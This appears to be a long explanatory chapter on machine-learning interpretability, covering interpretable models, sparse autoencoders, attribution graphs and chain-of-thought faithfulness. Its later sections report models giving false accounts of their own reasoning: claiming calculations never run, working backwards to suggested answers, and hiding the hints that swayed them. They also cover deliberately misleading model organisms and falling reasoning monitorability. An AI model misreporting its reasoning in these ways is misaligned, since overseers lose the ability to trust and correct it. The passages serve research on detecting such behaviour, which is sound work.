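Rudin explains the success of simple models with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Here f is a model, L is its loss and ε is the margin. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Having many models within the margin is underspecification, and Rudin, like D'Amour and colleagues, sees the wider choice of models as an advantage.

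Suppose one candidate model in 1,000 is simple enough to read, and simplicity has nothing to do with accuracy. A Rashomon set of 100 models then has about a 10% chance of including a readable one, and a set of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. But simplicity and accuracy may be related. If a task needs a complicated model, the simple ones won't be accurate enough to be in the set, however large it is.

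Noise in the data makes the assumption more plausible. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that nobody could predict from the application, so a more complex model can add little accuracy. Noise also makes it hard to compare the accuracy of different models. In a test on 1,000 applicants, a measured accuracy of 70% typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. Rudin told Scallan that she and her collaborators have now proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

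Equally good models can rely on different inputs, as the three lending networks did. Rudin therefore suggests examining the whole set of good models to find which inputs matter to all of them and which matter only to some.

If accurate readable models are common, lawmakers could require them. European law gives people a right to an explanation in some cases, but not to a readable model. Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin's less strict proposal would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud (2026) in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head.

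### Images and named concepts

Simple models perform worse than complicated ones when the inputs have no individual meaning. A short list of rules about pixel brightness can't recognise a bird, and a short list of rules about individual words can't write a paragraph. Images also tend to be less noisy than loan records, since people can usually agree on what a photograph shows, so using a more complicated model can improve performance more. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved performance in computer vision.

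For images, Rudin proposes making part of the network readable. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A deep network still computes the similarities, however, so a reader can see which patches count as similar but not why.

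In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts named concepts from an image, and a small second part makes the decision from those predictions alone. For a knee X-ray, the first part might score bone spurs at 0.9 and a narrowed joint at 0.1. If the second part computes 0.6 × spurs + 0.4 × narrowing and refers patients who score at least 0.5, this patient scores 0.58 and is referred. A doctor who sees that the apparent spurs are a flaw in the image can set their score to 0. The total then falls to 0.04 and the model no longer refers the patient, because the image affects the decision only through the concept scores.

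### Leakage

The scores can carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose every patient in the training data has bone spurs. Half come from a hospital where everybody needed surgery and half from a clinic where nobody did, and images from the two places look slightly different. If the network gives all the patients the same spur score, the second part can't distinguish them, and its best prediction for each is a 50% chance of surgery.

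Now suppose the first part scores spurs at 0.99 for the hospital's patients and 0.98 for the clinic's. The second part can multiply the score by 1,000 and subtract 985, which gives 5 and −5. The logistic function converts these to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. The table shows the average losses, where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

| Spur scores | Loss on the concept | Loss on the decision | Total |
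|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every patient | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 at the hospital, 0.98 at the clinic | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

Training both parts together therefore makes the leak more likely. A doctor would see "bone spurs: present" for every patient, even though the decision depends on where the X-ray was taken.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but it would also discard real uncertainty about whether a patient has spurs. A network with many concepts could still encode the hospital by giving the wrong value for a concept that rarely matters. If the first part is trained separately, on the concept labels alone, training no longer rewards it for passing on this information, though the scores might still differ between the two places by accident.

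In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a related result about explanations that select inputs instead of scoring concepts. In the systems they study, one network selects the important inputs and replaces the others with a fixed value such as 0, and a second network makes a prediction from what remains. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty for each selected input, which seems a natural way to get short, accurate explanations.

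In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The temperature decides the outcome every day, so an accurate explanation always includes it. But the first network can select the temperature only on cold days, and the second can learn that a blank means a warm day. The predictions are still perfect, and if half the days are warm, the average penalty is halved. The loss is therefore lower for an explanation that marks the temperature as unimportant on every warm day.

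Ellinson and colleagues conclude that the usual loss can be "an ill-posed proxy" for the intended one, because minimising it can mean leaving out inputs that matter. They derive a lower bound on the rate of such errors, and the rates they measured were often close to it.

To fix this, they replace a hidden input with a random value drawn from the data. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature, so it no longer signals a warm day. Ruling out leakage completely would require random values that are plausible given the visible inputs, and these are hard to generate. The researchers instead draw each value independently. A network could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations, but they found no leakage in their experiments.

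### Language models with few connections

Nobody has a complete list of concepts for a language model, so OpenAI's weight-sparse models limit the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero after each ordinary update. If only two of a neuron's weights can stay nonzero, for example, then 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

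The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with all other components frozen at their average values. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

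The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood the computation, because it led them to predict a failure. To decide whether to close a nested list with two brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. As the researchers predicted, the model failed on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

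These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components.

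Because sparse models are expensive, the researchers also tried using one to explain an existing ordinary model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

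### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small weight-sparse models on children's stories and also found smaller circuits in most comparisons. But the search could also find circuits that the model didn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl should continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned to do it. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about ten components.

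In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been using a different method. The search for an explanation was underspecified because several circuits fitted the examples equally well.

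Drori blames the search method, not weight-sparse training. He replaced removed components with zero, whereas OpenAI replaced them with averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but he thinks averages might have given more faithful ones.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain one weight at a time, which avoids the search. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

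Other researchers limit the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple stories. Each layer's main block has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can affect the output for any token. GPT-4o-mini described a sample of the neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether each would respond to new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction almost completely, with a median of 12.

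This may be a more efficient way to build readable models. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer can use eight active neurons instead of 64 without losing accuracy if it is about 2.3 times as wide. They based that estimate on very small models, so it may not hold for large ones. They also trained an ordinary, narrower layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each of its neurons combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. This is direct evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, at least in a small model.

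Special training may be less necessary than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models already describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and that researchers can trace circuits directly through the neurons.

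## Finding features and circuits inside a network

Few developers train networks to be readable, so researchers usually have to look for features and circuits in a network that is already trained. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, involves finding out what information the activations contain, which of it affects the output, and how the parts of the computation fit together.

### Probes

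A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked as singular or plural. If the probe then gives the right label for new inputs, the activations contain information about the labeled concept. Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could read syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations.

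A probe may find information that the network does not use. Suppose one layer of a lending network has two activations, one equal to the applicant's income and the other to a number representing her postcode. The next layer gives income a weight of 1 and the postcode a weight of 0. A probe can read the postcode perfectly, but no applicant's score depends on it.

A powerful probe may also learn to compute a concept that the network never computed. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its success with the real ones may come mostly from its own capacity.

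### Interventions

To test what a network relies on, researchers change an activation and watch the output. They can remove the activation, replace it with its value from another input, or shift the whole layer's activations in some direction. In the lending network, changing only the postcode activation leaves the score the same, which correctly shows that the score doesn't depend on that activation.

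But the result can mislead if the researcher pushes the layer in the direction a probe has found. In the earlier lending records, the postcode figure was always twice the income figure. A postcode probe trained on those records by gradient descent, starting from zero, ends with weights of 0.4 on the income activation and 0.8 on the postcode activation. It is always right on those records. For example, for an income of 1 and a postcode of 2, it gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2. Adding half of this direction to the layer raises the income activation by 0.2 and the postcode activation by 0.4. The network uses only income, so its score rises by 0.2 because of the change in the income activation, but the researcher could conclude that the network relies on postcodes.

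In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model depended on the grammatical properties that linear probes could detect in its activations. They removed the information the probes used and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. How easily a probe could detect a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It is a small network that converts a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then uses f to reconstruct x:

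f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching number in f is how much of that direction the autoencoder adds. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero for any input. The multiplier λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the directions.

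The earlier example of a network that represents "dog" as (0.6, 0.8) and "car" as (0.8, −0.6) shows why the second term is necessary. An autoencoder could reconstruct every input perfectly with one feature for each concept's direction, or with features that copy the two activations. For a photograph of a dog, the dog feature has a strength of 1, while the magnitudes of the copied activations add up to 1.4, and the same is true for a car. If both are present, copying gives the lower total, 1.6 compared with 2. When the two concepts occur independently and equally often, the dog and car features have the lower average penalty as long as each concept is present in less than two thirds of photographs. The method therefore depends on the assumption that real features are rare.

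The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder estimates it as f, the feature adds (1 − f)² + λf to the loss, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

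Another distortion, called feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. Suppose the word "lion" activates two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that start with L and one for lions. Training penalises the total strength of the active features, which is 1 + 1 = 2 if both are used. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the word equally well at a strength of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a lion feature that includes the initial letter, and the "starts with L" feature doesn't activate for "lion". A researcher who used it to find every word starting with L would miss some, with no obvious pattern. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's method for tracing computations, mentions a possible feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

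General features can also split into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes with "during". No single feature was active for all twelve, and features became more specific as the researchers increased the number of features.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the features to make the total similarity as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. This test is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of about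 45 degrees, but the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another autoencoder was unrelated. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with the basic penalty than for TopK, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found overlap above 90%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

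The missing features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to uncommon surface forms of text. In artificial data with known features, different autoencoders found the same small region of the activation space but divided it into different directions. Two researchers could therefore agree on which region matters but describe different features within it.

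### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a sparse autoencoder's features are typically combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing a feature through a layer produces an enormous circuit. They instead used a transcoder, which predicts the output of one of a transformer's blocks of neurons from the block's input, using a wider layer in which few features are active. Researchers can then follow the computation through the transcoder's features instead of the original neurons.

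Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Its loss, added up over the layers, has the form

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

Here y is a block's real output, ŷ is the prediction, a_i is a feature's activation, d_i contains the directions the feature writes to, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so every strongly active feature adds nearly λ to the second term, however strong it is. That term is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

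Replacing a model's blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The one built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 of them active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest prompts.

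To study one prompt, they correct these errors by adding error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to predict. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from, at the values the original model computed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, and each feature's input is a simple sum. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and an error node that adds 0.1. Its total input is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.8.

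An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential parts and group related features by hand. Removing nine tenths of the features and other nodes typically reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

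The graph contained both direct connections from Dallas to Austin and a longer route. In the longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promoted "say Austin".

These arrows describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

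The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping features. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so some later part of the model must combine a state with the request for a capital.

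The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from this route and how much from the shortcut. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is stronger than removing them. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried the change at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. These experiments are good evidence that the route exists, but they may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on it.

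According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method. *ADAG* (2026) applied an automated version to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the group of features labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Many other groups had labels about other states but hardly affected the answer. Somebody who read the labels without testing the groups could easily have included them in the explanation.

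### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They did not define a measurable standard for "satisfying", so another team might estimate a different success rate.

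Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to output "Sally", but not that the model attended to that name because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified the right year.

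Error nodes can hide parts of a model's computation. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitalization and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress these features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive.

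A replacement model can also reach the right result in a different way from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Using one feature instead of seven lowers the penalty and makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model performs. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

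### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect match between a circuit and a model's behaviour doesn't make the circuit the only possible explanation. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), p₁ = ReLU(a − b), p₂ = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is h₁ − 2h₂ + p₁ + p₂, and it answers yes if this is above 0.5.

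| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ − 2h₂ | p₁ + p₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Each pair of neurons correctly computes the XOR of a and b on its own. The first pair checks for "at least one, but not both", and the second checks for "a without b, or b without a". A researcher who found either circuit would see no errors and might not look for the other.

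Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned this task. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations.

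Méloux and colleagues then started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the activations. In this stricter test, researchers replace an activation with its value from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the example, the first pair of neurons alone could be read as h₁ computing the final answer by itself, since h₁ equals 1 only when exactly one input is 1. But if both inputs are 1 and a researcher sets h₁ to 1, the pair gives 1 − 2 = −1, which means no, while this reading predicts yes. In their experiments, several algorithms still passed the test perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different parts of the network.

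Large language models have too many candidate circuits to list, since even a network with 300 components has about 2 × 10^90 possible subsets. In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit search problem are intractable even for simple layered networks, and that some remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, like those for verification, and the researchers also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

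In practice, researchers score components individually, but this can fail badly when components compensate for one another. In the four-neuron network, removing h₁, p₁ or p₂ alone changes no answers, but removing h₂ makes the network answer yes when both inputs are 1. A search that kept only the neurons whose removal alone changes an answer would keep just h₂, and the resulting circuit would always answer no.

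### Tests on models with known rules

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow known rules, so that they could check explanations against those rules. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, for example about a car, using a decision tree that depended on one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and others learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts.

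GPT-5.1 received ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and guessed the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used the guess to predict 90 other decisions. The table gives the average accuracy. The last method searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without using a language model or the copy's internals.

| Information used | Copies trained without explanations | Truthful copies | Misleading copies |
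|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradients helped by about three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit over seeing the decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while most other methods mainly reflected which facts were in the input. Probes have the same limitation, since they can detect information that the network doesn't use. The tree search did nearly as well as the best internal method for the misleading copies, though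 it had the advantage of searching only for trees when the rule was a tree.

The test may be unfair to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The researchers used publicly available ones, which other people had trained before the rules existed, so these tools may have had no features for those rules. But an auditor using ready-made tools would have the same problem.

### How training changes readability

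All the Pando copies came from one fine-tuning method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the method matters. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so that they can test whether their tools find it. The team made 61 model organisms from two small language models, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

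Some training methods still made quirks much easier for the tools to find than others did, but the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the underlying model. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had built them into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in practice than adding them afterwards.

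The team also made 96 models by distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, identified the quirk with 41.1% accuracy in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in comparable distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the tools detect traces left by fine-tuning on unnatural text, which the distilled models were never trained on.

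Most of the best results also required comparing the model with a version from before it learned the quirk, which developers of a new model often don't have. Sparse autoencoders produced so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so a larger model with a dangerous behaviour might be easier or harder to interpret. A tool's success on one kind of fine-tuned model is weak evidence that it would find a problem that arose in ordinary training.

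### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to do with such incomplete methods. Barez and colleagues call the two positions ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. The ambitious goal is a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues, who hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let developers check that a model will never lie. A partial account can't establish this, because the unexplained part could contain an exception.

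In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now preferred to choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether anything more complicated does better. It changed its approach partly because it had found earlier that year that sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data. Pando supports comparing complicated methods with simple ones, since circuit tracing would have looked moderately successful if nobody had measured how well the ten decisions did alone.

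Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal the same month, arguing that researchers were making measurable progress by finding smaller circuits that still accounted for a model's behaviour, including in weight-sparse models. Supporters also think that knowing the cause of a behaviour is the best way to predict what a model will do in untested situations. A tool's success on today's test problems gives no such reason to expect it to keep working, and *The Model Organism Lottery* shows how much that success can depend on how researchers made the problems.

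Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist can accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it, even if it isn't unique. How much this gives up depends on which inputs matter. The two halves of the four-neuron network agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, so either half is enough to predict the network's output for those inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the first half gives 1 and the second gives 0. The whole network outputs yes, but someone who had found only the second half would have predicted no.

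## Explanations in words

Understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A language model will explain its own answer in seconds when asked. Researchers have also trained other models to read a model's activations and describe them in ordinary sentences. Both kinds of explanation are much easier to read than a graph of features, which also makes them easy to accept without checking whether they are faithful.

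### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The model follows two paths at once. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

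When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach. The graph showed the two parallel paths instead.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without a guide. The training loss makes this likely. When a text explains a sum, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the writer's words, which usually describe carrying. If the text contains only "36 + 59 = 95", the loss depends on the probability of "95", however the network arrived at it. Neither calculation compares the explanation with the computation. A true account of the two paths would have a higher loss than a description of carrying, because hardly anybody writes such accounts. Human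 raters couldn't easily correct the mistake in later training either, since they can't see the paths and the school method sounds right.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text is input to the model while it writes the rest. A written step can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, but it doesn't have to be.

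Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful explanations in Claude. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. If the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

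Another way to test written reasoning is to change it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their main finding as large variation between tasks, so a model may depend on its written steps for one kind of question and hardly at all for another.

### Experiments with hints

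The best-known measurements of faithfulness use hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changes their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little and then stopped helping. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

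In March 2026 Young published a larger study of 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of the variation between models.

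| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

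The models reported hints that involved breaking rules more often than they reported social pressure. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young also describes, found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1. On logic puzzles, it reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Testing only for suspicious influences would therefore make the reasoning look more complete than it is.

The newer rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall and 53.9% for the professor hint. A second method,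 which first searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to three judge models, found 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. The word search counts a response as acknowledgement even if the model mentions the professor and then invents another reason for agreeing with her.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers.

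*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option, find a real argument for it, and rely on that argument. Reasoning that gave only the argument would be incomplete but true. The hint test counts this as a failure. It can also count a failure when the hint had no effect, because a model that wavers between options may choose the hinted one for some other reason.

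Oversight requires a model's written reasoning to contain enough for a reader to notice a problem, but not to mention everything. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it differs from accuracy. A trace can contain only true statements and omit the one fact that a reader needed, or it can misdescribe the calculation and still reveal that the model is about to delete the wrong files. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. Developers therefore can't assume that written reasoning will remain as good a source of explanations as models improve, let alone get better. One reason for caution is that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning during training can change the text without changing the behaviour.

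### Whether a model can detect its own internal states

The addition example shows that a model can describe its own computation incorrectly, but it might still have some access to its internals. One of the field's core hypotheses listed by Barez and colleagues is "privileged access", the idea that a model can have information about its internal states that an observer couldn't work out from its inputs and outputs.

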